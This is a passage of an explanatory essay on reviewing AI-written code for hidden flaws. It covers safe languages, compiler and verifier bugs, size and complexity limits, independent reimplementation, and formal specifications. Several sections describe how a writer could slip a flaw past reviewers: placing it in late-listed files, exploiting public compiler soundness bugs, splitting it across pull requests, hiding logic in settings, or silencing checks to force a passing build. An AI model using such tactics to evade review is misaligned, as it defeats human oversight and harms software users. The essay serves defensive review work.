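It is harder to tell what caused the differences in these figures, because changes weren't randomly assigned to languages. Developers may use Rust more for new components and C++ more for altering old ones, and altering old components would be riskier in any language. Many developers worked in both languages, but the two groups weren't identical. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024 because developers gained expertise, so the language probably wasn't the only influence.

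A shorter review isn't necessarily a better one. Google's engineers said in a 2022 survey that Rust was easier to review, which fits the idea that the compiler had already done some of the checking. But reviewers might also trust Rust code more and look less closely. The low rollback rate is some evidence against that, but it is weak evidence about hidden flaws because developers only roll back a change after somebody notices a problem. The figures also don't separate AI-written changes from the rest.

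### Vyper, a language designed for auditors

Programmers use Vyper to write smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. The Vyper documentation puts simplicity for the reader ahead of simplicity for the writer, and aims to make it "maximally difficult to write misleading code". The designers left out several features that other languages offer:

- Modifiers attach code from elsewhere in the file to a function. One with an innocent name could change data or add conditions that the reader doesn't see.
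- Class inheritance lets a program take functions from other files, and the reader has to work out which version runs.
- Overloading gives one name or symbol several meanings. A call with one input might print a greeting, while a call to the same name with two inputs steals money.
- Inline assembly puts low-level instructions in the middle of a program. A reader could then no longer find every use of a variable by searching for its name.
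- Recursion and unlimited loops make it impossible to calculate in advance the most that a call could cost to run.
- Binary fractions can't represent some simple decimals, such as 0.2, exactly. Vyper's decimal format can, and having one format for fractions also leaves no room for the confusion between two formats that won Åkesson the Underhanded C Contest.

None of this protected the users of several contracts in July 2023. When one contract pays another, the recipient's code can run before the payer's function has finished. If the payer hasn't yet updated its records, the recipient can call back and use the old ones, for example to withdraw the same money again. Vyper offered a lock to prevent this. The programmer marked each function with the name of a lock, and functions marked with the same name should have shared it, so that nobody could enter one function while another was running.

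According to the Vyper team's post-mortem, the failure came from an attempted bug fix. Version 0.2.14 of the compiler could store a lock in the same place as other data. While fixing this in version 0.2.15, the developers removed the code that reused a lock when its name appeared again, so every function got its own lock. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows the effect in a compiled contract, where the function for adding money checked storage slot 0 and the function for removing it checked slot 2. An attacker could therefore enter one function while the other was still running.

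No test covered two functions sharing a lock, although that was the only reason for giving locks names. The fault went undetected for four months in 2021. In the description of the first part of the fix, the fault was called "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug", and nobody warned the owners of contracts already running. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimated the thefts at $70 million, which well-meaning hackers reduced to about $52 million by using the same flaw to recover money.

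A reviewer could have read the source code of these contracts perfectly and still approved them. The omitted features played no part in the attack, so the case isn't evidence that leaving them out was a mistake. But anyone who relies on a language's guarantee also relies on the compiler that implements it. Contracts that updated their records before paying anyone were safe despite the bug, and a reviewer can check that order in the source. Updating first isn't always possible, since some functions can't finish until the other contract returns a result.

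Widely used compilers have bugs too. *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, which Rust's compiler and many C compilers use to produce machine code.

### Programs that Linux refuses to run

Linux's eBPF feature lets people run small programs inside the kernel, for example to monitor network traffic. A memory error there could crash the whole computer or give an attacker control of it, so Linux restricts which programs it will load. Before a program runs, the eBPF verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks what each value might be. It checks fixed safety rules and, unlike SPARK's verifier, does not check the program against a specification written for it.

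When a program looks up an entry in a table, the lookup might find nothing, so the verifier marks the result as possibly empty and rejects the program if it uses the result without first testing for that. The verifier also tracks the range of each number. If a program reads item n of a list, the verifier has to prove that n can't be past the end of the list. It rejects the program if it can't prove this, or if the program has too many paths to examine. Some rejected programs are safe, and programmers have to rewrite them in a form that the verifier can check.

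The guarantee holds only if the verifier is correct, and the verifier is itself a complicated program. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) describes a batch of verifier fixes from September 2026. In one bug, comparing two pointers could wrongly remove the "possibly empty" mark, so an unsafe program passed. Other bugs let through programs that accessed memory outside their data. Users without special privileges could have exploited such bugs to crash the kernel or gain more control of the machine. In December, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reported that Anthropic's researchers had used AI to find more than 100 bugs in the verifier.

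The researchers also found several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler. One allowed a program written entirely in safe Rust to read freed memory. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), five lines of code are enough to trigger it. The program borrows an element of a nested array and discards the inner array while still calculating the element's index. The compiler doesn't connect the two steps. The bug dated from April 2019 and was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar issues.

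Programmers are unlikely to write something so odd by accident, and Android's figures suggest that ordinary Rust code rarely hits these gaps. The risk is greater with a writer who looks for a way past the reviewer, because the list of open issues is public and code that exploits one contains nothing that marks it as dangerous. Running the tests under Miri, a tool that checks a Rust program for memory errors as it runs, gives some protection. Miri caught the five-line example, but it can only catch errors in code that the tests run.

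### Auditing the escape hatches

Most restricted languages have escape hatches, because some jobs are impossible without them. In Rust, programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` to permit operations that the compiler can't check, such as using a raw memory address or calling a C library. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there. Vander Stoep reports that unsafe Rust has had fewer bugs per line than C or C++, and suggests that extra scrutiny may be one reason.

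Android's one near miss was an overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Android's memory allocator had put guard pages, which no program may touch, around the block of memory. The overflow therefore caused a crash instead of silent damage, and attackers couldn't have exploited it. Kroah-Hartman gave the example of one of the first Rust components in Linux, which displays a QR code after a crash. It received a block of memory and its size but never checked the size.

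Because `unsafe` is a keyword, an audit can start by using a tool to list every use. The compiler can also reject it in the parts of a program that don't need it. For each remaining block, the author should explain in a comment why the block is necessary and what conditions make it safe. The reviewer then checks that the rest of the program ensures those conditions.

Reviewers also need to read the code that an unsafe block's safety depends on. For example, a block might read item n of a list without checking that n is in range, because earlier code guarantees it. A later edit to that code could break the guarantee, and the diff would not contain the word `unsafe`. The team can prevent this by putting the block and everything its safety depends on into one small module that other code can't interfere with, and fully reviewing any change to that module.

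Other languages also let programmers bypass checks. A C programmer can silence an analyser's warning or record a deviation from MISRA C. A SPARK programmer can exclude a function from proof or tell the verifier to assume a condition. In Python and TypeScript, a comment can turn off type checking for a line. An AI agent that has to produce a passing build could use any of these, so the automatic checks should count them and block any increase until a person approves it.

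The team's rules also don't cover dependencies, the outside packages a program uses, unless somebody extends the rules to include them. Help Net Security reported that NOVA's findings included 1,280 flaws in such packages and 4,141 cases in which another program's code reached a vulnerable package.

### What changes for the refund function

Suppose the shop rewrites its refund function in safe Rust. The function can no longer read outside the customer's data. It must also handle a missing approval explicitly, because Rust has no general "empty" value that could pass for an approval. A total can still wrap round to a wrong number unless the team turns on overflow checks in the released program. The compiler will also still accept the logic errors from earlier: the wrong limit, the wrong comparison and the gift-card branch that skips the approval check.

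The team can use a type to prevent the gift-card fault. This goes beyond a safe subset because it writes part of the requirement into the code. Khachaturov recommends converting data into a type that can't hold invalid values, instead of checking the data and passing it on unchanged. The shop could define a `PayableRefund` type that only one function can create, after checking the amount and the approval. If the payment code accepts only that type, a gift-card branch that skipped the checks wouldn't compile, because it would have no `PayableRefund` to pass on.

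The reviewer can then concentrate on the function that creates a `PayableRefund` instead of following every route to a payment. The reviewer still has to check that this function compares the approval with the right refund and the amount with the right limit, because the compiler can't.

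## Limiting size and asking for the simplest solution

Someone still has to read the function that creates a `PayableRefund`, so its length matters. Telling an AI to "write it simply" doesn't help much, because it gives the reviewer no grounds for rejecting a long answer. To enforce simplicity, a team needs measurable limits.

### Rules that a tool can check

The refund shop might adopt these:

| Rule | How to check it |
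|---|---|
| A change adds or alters at most 200 lines | Count the lines in the diff |
| No function is longer than 60 lines | A linter counts them |
| Code goes at most three levels deep, such as an `if` inside a loop inside another `if` | A linter measures the depth |
| A new dependency needs separate approval | Compare the full list of packages before and after, including those that the new package brings with it |
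| No dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose result nothing uses | Analysers find some of it, and a record of which lines run in testing points to more |
| Every line serves a named requirement | Authors label the code, and the reviewer checks a sample |

Size limits are judgement calls. Holzmann limits C functions to 60 lines. Google's guide for its engineers, reproduced in Advinans' *Small CLs*, says that 100 lines is usually reasonable for a whole change and 1,000 is usually too large. It lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone. Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, advises developers to keep changes under 500 lines, including tests. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a developer who can't review more than 50 lines well. It also notes that there is very little quantitative guidance on the subject.

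The rule that each line must trace to a requirement is the hardest to automate. The shop could call its approval rule REFUND-2 and have programmers cite that name in a comment beside the code. A tool can confirm that every function cites a real requirement and that every requirement is cited, but not that the code serves the requirement it cites. A rough check is to delete a line and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, either the line serves no requirement or the tests don't cover the one it serves.

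### Counting branches

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, measures how much a function branches. To calculate it, draw the function as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each way of moving from one step to the next. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity is E − N + 2. For most functions this is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. This Python function decides whether the shop may pay a refund:

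```
def may_pay(r, approvals):
    if r.amount <= 0:
        return False
    if r.amount <= 500:
        return True
    for a in approvals:
        if a.refund_id == r.id and a.by_manager:
            return True
    return False
```

The graph has nine nodes: four branching statements, four `return` statements and the exit. Each branching statement has two edges leading out and each `return` has one, which makes twelve edges in total. The complexity is 12 − 9 + 2 = 5. Some tools also count the `and` as a decision and report 6. McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10.

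Cyclomatic complexity doesn't account for nesting. Four `if` statements score 5 whether they are in a row or inside one another, although the nested version makes a reader keep track of four conditions at once. Cognitive complexity, a newer measure from Sonar, adds one point for each branch and another for each level of nesting around it, so the row scores 4 and the nested version scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

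Neither function length nor cyclomatic complexity predicts well where the faults are or whether a reader will understand the code. Martin Shepperd argued in 1988 that cyclomatic complexity was largely a stand-in for the number of lines, since longer functions tend to have more branches. A team that already limits function length may therefore learn little from measuring complexity as well. In 2017 Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures of code with how well developers understood it, and none predicted understanding well.

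Cognitive complexity has done somewhat better. In 2020 Marvin Muñoz Barón, Marvin Wyrich and Stefan Wagner pooled data from earlier experiments and found that people took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it harder to understand. The results were mixed on whether they also understood it less accurately. Accuracy matters more than speed for catching hidden flaws, because a reviewer who confidently misreads the code can approve a flaw in it.

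*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, were more likely to catch a security defect when the file had a higher cyclomatic complexity. Perhaps they read complicated files more carefully. A high score is still a good reason to ask for simpler code, but reviewers need to read low-scoring files carefully too.

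### Change size and the defects reviewers find

The evidence for keeping changes small is stronger. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment in which 50 participants reviewed small changes significantly better than longer, more complex ones.

However, an author with 600 lines to add can meet a size limit by submitting three changes of 200, and the reviewer still has 600 lines to read. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar case with 28 professional developers and students. Half reviewed a single pull request that mixed two separate pieces of work on a small Java game, and the other half reviewed the same code as two pull requests. Splitting the change reduced false alarms but did not increase the number of defects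 found. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it is a closer test of a size limit than a comparison of small tasks with large ones.

Reviewers' attention fades even within a modest change. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment that used a change of five Java files with two planted bugs. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that the experiment's 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so an author who wanted to hide something could put it in a file whose name comes late in the alphabet.

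Rahman and colleagues also examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, each of which changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered, by about 8.7%, the odds that a given file would receive a comment. If that rate holds throughout, the odds of a file receiving a comment in a 20-file change are about a fifth of those in a two-file change.

Their results on later bugs are harder to interpret. They looked at files that developers soon changed again, and counted how often the second change was a bug fix. The share was over 60% after changes to two or three files, 35% after changes to ten files, and over 59% after changes to more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. But a later bug fix doesn't prove that the earlier change caused the bug, and developers may make many tiny changes in code that is already troublesome.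 The overall relationship was also weak. Rahman and colleagues advise against treating ten files as an ideal, and recommend splitting work into pieces that make sense on their own.

How widely a change spreads may matter more than its length. In the Chromium OS study, the number of directories a change touched was the best of nine predictors of whether reviewers would catch a security defect, and reviewers missed more of these defects as that number rose. The shop could limit files and directories as well as lines, since a 150-line change to one function is probably easier to check than 50 lines across ten directories.

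### Size and complexity in AI-written changes

The typical AI-written change is about the same size as a human one. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people. The median agent change was 90 lines across three files, and the median human change was 88 lines across four. The shop's limit of 200 lines would therefore let the typical agent change through. It might still stop the largest ones, but their size can't be determined from medians.

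Agents' changes also get less discussion. In a study of code review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human changes, and that projects merged the agents' changes several times faster. We can't tell from comment counts whether less of the agents' code needed comment or reviewers gave it less attention.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University followed 518 open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents. Of these, 401 showed no sign of earlier AI use and 117 had already used AI-assisted code editors. The researchers compared each project's development after adoption with that of similar projects that had not adopted agents by then, and adjusted for differences such as the amount of code.

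| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +77% | No clear change |
| Warnings from a static analyser | +18% | +19%, but too uncertain to rule out no change |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

After adopting agents, the projects that had already used AI editors became more complex without adding noticeably more code. Agents may not have caused the whole increase, because complexity in these projects was already higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu call such early differences concerning. A project that was starting on something ambitious might have become more complex anyway and adopted agents for that work. Most projects in the study adopted agents in spring or summer 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger agents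 of late 2026.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found a similar pattern in projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor. Complexity rose by 41.6% and warnings by 30.3%. Both increases lasted, but development speed rose significantly only in the first two months. The Carnegie Mellon researchers followed this study's method, so the two studies share some weaknesses and aren't fully independent evidence.

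Neither study shows whether the extra complexity was unnecessary or hid any flaws. But both suggest a gap in per-change limits, because a project can grow steadily harder to read while every change stays under 200 lines. A team can add a limit for the whole project by having the automatic checks record its total complexity and require an explanation for any change that raises it by more than a set amount.

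### Making less code reachable

Code that outsiders can't reach does less harm if it contains a flaw. Anthropic applied this idea in October 2026, when its researchers used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that they found 493 issues, including code that outsiders could reach without good reason and combinations of settings that weakened protection. Eleven of the projects were meant to restrict functions to logged-in users, but all eleven contained code that was unintentionally reachable before login. Anthropic said these weaknesses were not immediately exploitable on their own.

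OpenSSH, the remote-login program, contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new kind of digital signature. Anyone on the internet could send a server a key of this type, and the server would process it before checking whether the administrator allowed such keys. A flaw in that code might therefore have exposed even servers that had disabled them.

The fix was to check first. According to the release notes for version 10.5 (OpenSSH, 2026), Anthropic's Christopher Rohlf suggested the change, and the new order removed "at least some" of the exposed code. Claude then found that a sender could get round the check by lying about the key's type, or by using a certificate to reach the signature code by another route. The developers added further checks inside the code that reads the keys. In a default installation of version 10.6, about a fifth less code was reachable before login.

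This benefit didn't require anyone to find a vulnerability in the signature code or delete the code, and administrators who want the feature can still turn it on. But a fifth less code doesn't necessarily mean a fifth fewer flaws. Flaws may fall by more than a fifth here, because new experimental code has had less testing than the rest. Even so, in the invented model from earlier, cutting the possible flaws from 100 to 80 lowers the searching writer's chance of success only from 92% to 87%.

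### How code can obey the limits and still hide a flaw

A writer can get under a line limit by packing more into each line. This single line looks like a shorter version of the body of `may_pay`:

```
return r.amount > 0 and r.amount <= 500 or any(a.refund_id == r.id and a.by_manager for a in approvals)
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so the test for a positive amount applies only to refunds that don't need approval. If a manager mistakenly approves a refund of minus 20 dollars, this version allows it and may take money from the customer. The longer version rejects it at the first test. The flaw is a missing pair of brackets. A tool that counts only branching statements scores the flawed line at 1 and the correct function at 5. The shop could use a linter to require brackets wherever an expression mixes `and` and `or`, and to limit the number of conditions in an expression.

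Another way to shorten the code is to move the logic elsewhere. If the author replaces 100 lines of currency conversion with an outside package, the diff may shrink to two lines, but someone has to trust more code. A well-known package with many users may still be the better choice, but an obscure one needs as much review as new code, so its lines should count towards the limit. The team should pin the exact version, or the package's owner could change the code after the review.

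Logic can also move into settings, where reviewers may pay it less attention. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the 25 projects had more than 17,000 configuration options. An average project therefore had about 680 options and roughly 230,000 possible pairs, too many to check by hand. Claude found 162 risky combinations that the programs accepted without a warning or an explanation in the documentation. Of these, 94 silently turned off a security control.

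In four unrelated projects, for example, administrators could block computers by name, and a separate setting controlled whether the server looked up the names of connecting computers. With lookups off, the server compared the blocked name with the computer's numerical address, found no match and let the computer in. Each setting is reasonable on its own. A program can prevent the problem by refusing to start when its settings conflict, and Claude proposed such changes.

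Splitting a large change can separate the parts of a flaw in the same way. Suppose one pull request adds a `rerun` option that lets staff rerun a failed batch of refunds without collecting the approvals again. A week later, another pull request saves thirty lines by making the customer refund form pass all its fields straight to the refund function. Together they let a customer skip approval by adding a `rerun` field to the form. Each change is short and has a plausible purpose, and different people may review them. The agents in SpecBench created a similar problem by accident when they wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination.

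A real attacker combined several of these methods against XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. The attacker contributed useful work for about two years and became one of the project's maintainers, then added harmful code disguised as test data. The release package differed from the public source code, and a script in the package extracted the harmful code when people built the library. A developer at Microsoft discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. A limit on function length would not have helped, because the harmful code wasn't in any function that a reviewer would read.

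To catch flaws spread over several changes, the team can review the combined diff since the last full review, at least for the parts that handle money or permissions. The combined diff is again a large change to review, so this works best where those parts are small. The team should also build its releases from the reviewed source and require an explanation for any file that people can't read as text.

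Asking for shorter code can also lead to the removal of code that the program needs. The first check in `may_pay` looks redundant if the website already rejects negative amounts. Deleting it saves two lines, and every test that goes through the website still passes. The fault appears only when the shop starts taking refund requests by phone. Heartbleed's missing length check and the loss of Vyper's shared locks also went unnoticed in ordinary use.

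The deletion test described earlier is therefore unsafe for checks on input, permissions and errors, which handle rare cases. The shop could leave these checks out of its line count, so authors gain nothing by removing them, and require a person to approve any removal. Anthropic took similar care with the code it proposed to close off. Claude had to show that the modified program gave the same results as the original on the project's own tests and on a second set, and it referred any change that would affect a non-default configuration to a person. The second set of tests helps, but a check that neither set exercises could still be removed.

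### Comparing a change with independently written versions

A fixed limit takes no account of how hard the task is. Two hundred lines is generous for the refund function and hopeless for a compiler. A team can get a better sense of how much code a task needs by having others attempt it:

1. Give the requirement to two or three other writers, people or AI models, without showing them the submitted code. Ask each for the plainest program that meets it.
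2. Compare the lengths, the complexity and the outside packages that each version uses.
3. Run all the versions on the same large set of inputs, including random and deliberately awkward ones, and investigate every disagreement.

Suppose the submitted refund code has 400 lines and the other versions have 25, 30 and 45. The reviewer can ask what the extra 350 or so lines do. They might handle a request that the payment company accepts but never confirms, where a second attempt would pay the customer twice. In that case the shop needs the code, and the reviewer has found a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the author can't give a reason for the extra lines, the shop can use one of the short versions instead.

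Agreement between versions of a program is weaker evidence that they are correct if the versions tend to share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have with unrelated errors. AI models trained on similar code may well share mistakes too.

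Shared mistakes are less of a problem when judging whether the complexity was necessary, because one short version that does the whole job shows that it wasn't. The reviewer still has to make sure that the short version didn't leave out a check. If every version is long, the task may be difficult, or the models may all tend to write too much. A team that suspects the submitting model of planting flaws should get at least one version from a different company's model or from a person.

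Sometimes the longer program is justified because it is much faster. The team can then deploy the fast version and keep the simple one as a reference, checking that both give the same answers. If the team follows de Moura's suggestion and uses the simple version as the specification, a proof that the two versions are equivalent can replace that comparison.

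## Writing a specification that a reviewer can read

A slow, simple version of a program is only one form of specification. The right form depends on the rule the team wants to write down, and the choice of form affects how much the reviewer has to read.

### Forms of specification

The shop's `PayableRefund` type is already a small specification. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written software, describes two kinds of type that can express more. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type, such as requiring a whole-number amount to be greater than zero. A dependent type can relate several values to each other. In a function that multiplies two grids of numbers, it can require the first grid to have as many columns as the second has rows. Code that breaks either condition doesn't compile. Types suit rules about what a piece of data may look like, and a reviewer has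 to read each type only once for the whole program.

A property is a statement that should hold for every input, such as "saving a document and loading it again gives back the original". A tool can test it on thousands of random inputs without a proof. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent infer properties that popular packages should satisfy, and the agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. Such tests can also be developed into specifications for proofs, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which covers 123 libraries.

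Properties are easy to read, but they often leave much of a function's behavior unspecified. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a sorting function whose result must have no item larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy this property.

Contracts (preconditions and postconditions) suit a single function that other code relies on. For rules about a sequence of events, a state model works better. It lists the situations something can be in and the permitted moves between them. For example, a refund might begin as requested and end as rejected or paid. Refunds of up to 500 dollars may go straight from requested to paid, larger ones must be approved first, and a paid refund may not move to any other state. That last rule stops the shop from paying the same refund twice, which is hard to express in a contract for one call.

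*finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule of this kind for a blockchain. Any transaction the network accepts must still be able to pay its fees when it runs, because a failure to pay would halt the chain. The rule fits in a sentence, but proving it in Rocq took four person-weeks in 2025. The proof covers a model of the system, so the running code could still differ from it.

A reference program suits a task that has an obvious slow method and a complicated fast one. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, an essay on code review, uses the example of raising a number to a power. The obvious method multiplies repeatedly, so an exponent of a million needs a million multiplications. A faster method repeatedly squares the number and needs fewer than 40. Claude wrote the fast version in SPARK. The reference is a short function called `Power`, which defines any number to the power of 0 as 1,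 and each higher power as the number times the power before it.

The fast function's postcondition is that it returns the same result as `Power` for the same inputs, and SPARK's verifier proved it. The interface, which contains the reference and the postcondition, made up about a quarter of the code. The essayist would read only that part closely and glance at the rest to make sure the agent hadn't cheated.

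A reviewer can still misread this specification. The postcondition doesn't require the function to be fast, so the slow reference would satisfy it too. Another line of the interface makes the numbers wrap round to zero at 2^64, so someone who read only the postcondition would wrongly expect the true power. For 10^20, both functions return 7,766,279,631,452,241,920, and the proof still holds because they are wrong in the same way.

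Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer check which AI model wrote a reply. The system has a fast C++ checker for daily use and a slow Lean checker that serves as the reference. The developers proved their main security theorem about the Lean checker, and the two checkers agreed on every test. But the developers don't promise that their paper, Lean specification and running code all match, and somebody still has to read the Lean statements by hand.

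### The refund rule as a contract

Here is the shop's requirement as a contract in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The line numbers are only for reference, and `==>` means "implies".

```
1  method PayRefund(r: Refund, approvals: set<Approval>, ledger: Ledger) returns (paid: bool)
2    modifies ledger
3    requires r.cents > 0
4    ensures paid ==> ledger.payments == old(ledger.payments) + [Payment(r.customer, r.cents)]
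5    ensures !paid ==> ledger.payments == old(ledger.payments)
6    ensures paid && r.cents > 50000 ==>
7      exists a :: a in approvals && a.refundId == r.id && a.byManager
```

- Line 1 names the inputs: a refund, the approvals on file, and the ledger in which the shop records payments. The function answers yes or no to whether it paid.
- Line 2 lets the function change the ledger and nothing else. The approvals are a fixed input, so the function can't satisfy line 7 by adding one of its own.
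- Line 3 is the precondition. Amounts are in cents, which avoids fractions, and must be greater than zero.
- Line 4 applies when the function paid. The ledger must then be the old ledger plus exactly one payment, for the full amount, to the customer named in the refund.
- Line 5 applies when it didn't pay, and requires the ledger to stay as it was.
- Lines 6 and 7 are the approval rule. If the function paid more than 500 dollars, the approvals must include one that a manager gave for this refund. A refund of exactly 500 dollars needs no approval.

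These lines rule out several of the earlier faults, including the limit of 5,000, the approval that belongs to another refund, and the gift-card branch that skips the check. They rule out the gift-card fault even if the reviewer doesn't know that the code handles gift cards.

Line 3 makes Dafny's verifier check that other Dafny code never calls the function with a negative amount, but the verifier can't check a website written in another language. If the website sends a refund of minus 20 dollars, the contract guarantees nothing. Where calls come from unverified code, the shop should drop line 3 and add a postcondition that the function never pays an amount of zero or less.

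The contract also allows behaviour that the shop wouldn't want:

| What the function could do and still meet the contract | What the shop would have to add |
|---|---|
| Refuse every refund | A line stating when it must pay |
| Pay the same refund again whenever somebody calls it | The refund's number in each ledger entry, and an invariant that no number appears twice |
| Pay 4,000 dollars on an approval that a manager gave when the refund stood at 600 | The approved amount in each approval |
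| Refund more than the customer spent | A link from the refund to the original order |
| Record a payment that the bank never made | A stated assumption about the bank's service, with tests to check it |

Three of these gaps come from missing data. Under the current contract, nobody could write the rule against double payment, because a ledger entry holds only a customer and an amount. Only the shop can answer the policy questions, such as whether a customer may ask for two refunds of 300 dollars on one order.

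### A known rule makes bugs easier to find

A contract may help a reviewer even if nobody proves anything about the code. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A logic bug breaks a rule, often unwritten, that the program should obey, and it rarely causes the crashes that automatic tools detect.

As Help Net Security reported, the researchers collected 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. To rediscover a bug, the model had to supply an input for which the fixed and unfixed versions gave different results. Each method had three runs per bug, and one successful run counted as a rediscovery. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs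 in a run but received no scores until the run ended, so it couldn't use the grader to search for the answer.

The researchers compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model read the code and investigated whatever looked suspicious. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to argue that the code was correct, with no machine to check the argument. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs, and symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would make the program take each path. The model had only the source code in the blind trials, while in the informed trials it also had the invariant that the bug violated.

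| Method | Bugs found from source alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the source, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

With 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the gains from the invariant are too large for that. So the model could find most of the bugs it had missed in the blind trials once it knew what the code was supposed to do. Anthropic's researchers also said that the remaining difficulty was forming a hypothesis from the source code alone.

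This result is encouraging, but the experiment overstates how much specifications help. The researchers supplied only the invariant they knew was broken, which gave the model a hint about where to look as well as a rule. If a manager tells a reviewer to check that gift-card refunds need approval, the reviewer will go straight to the gift-card branch. A full specification of SQLite would contain many rules, nearly all of which the code obeys, and it might omit the one the code breaks. The scores of 20 and 21 are therefore best treated as upper limits. A fairer test would use a complete list of invariants written by someone who didn't know about the bugs.

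A team could get closer to the informed trials by running a separate AI review for each rule in its specification, but this would produce false alarms. With 200 rules and a 5% chance of a false report on each (both numbers are invented), every change would produce about ten. Requiring an input that demonstrates each violation would eliminate many of them. The experiment had a corrected version of each program to check such inputs against. A team reviewing new code doesn't, so it would need a rule precise enough for a tool to check the result.

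Memory may also have raised some of the scores. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs from 2024 or earlier, and at most one of the 11 newer ones. Nine of the bugs went unrecognised by every model. In blind code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other 12. Memory doesn't easily explain the gain from the invariant, since the model could have remembered the same bugs in the blind trials, though a familiar rule might have helped it recall them.

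*The Bug That Shipped*, a smaller study by Vagabond Research, found a similar pattern. It had five models write code for ten situations that often go wrong in live systems, then review their own work, over 3,000 trials. The models caught the critical failure 13% of the time in an ordinary review, but every time when asked what could break. One program retried failed requests after fixed delays, so thousands of customers' computers could retry at the same moment and overwhelm a recovering server. The models explained this problem when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called at once. That question nearly reveals the answer, so this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

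Written rules may add less as models get better at inferring them. In the blind code reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A model can work out what an image library should do because the format has a public standard and many other programs implement it. But even a more capable model can't determine whether the shop's limit should be 500 dollars or 5,000 if the only evidence is code that contains 5,000.

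### Reading the statement instead of the proof

A machine-checked proof saves the reviewer from looking for violations. Miranda argues that this makes oversight of AI manageable, since a person can check the short, readable part of an argument while the verifier checks the long part. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anyone who remembers school algebra can understand that statement, but the machine-checked proof that Anthropic's AI agents completed in September 2026 is about 13 million lines long.

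The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is longer still. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A reviewer reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Even Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

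The statement amounts to one line of Lean:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis concerns complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In the Lean version, if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is one half, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The exception for 1 would puzzle a mathematician, because the zeta function has no value there. But a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the Lean zeta function has a value at 1 and the statement excludes that case.

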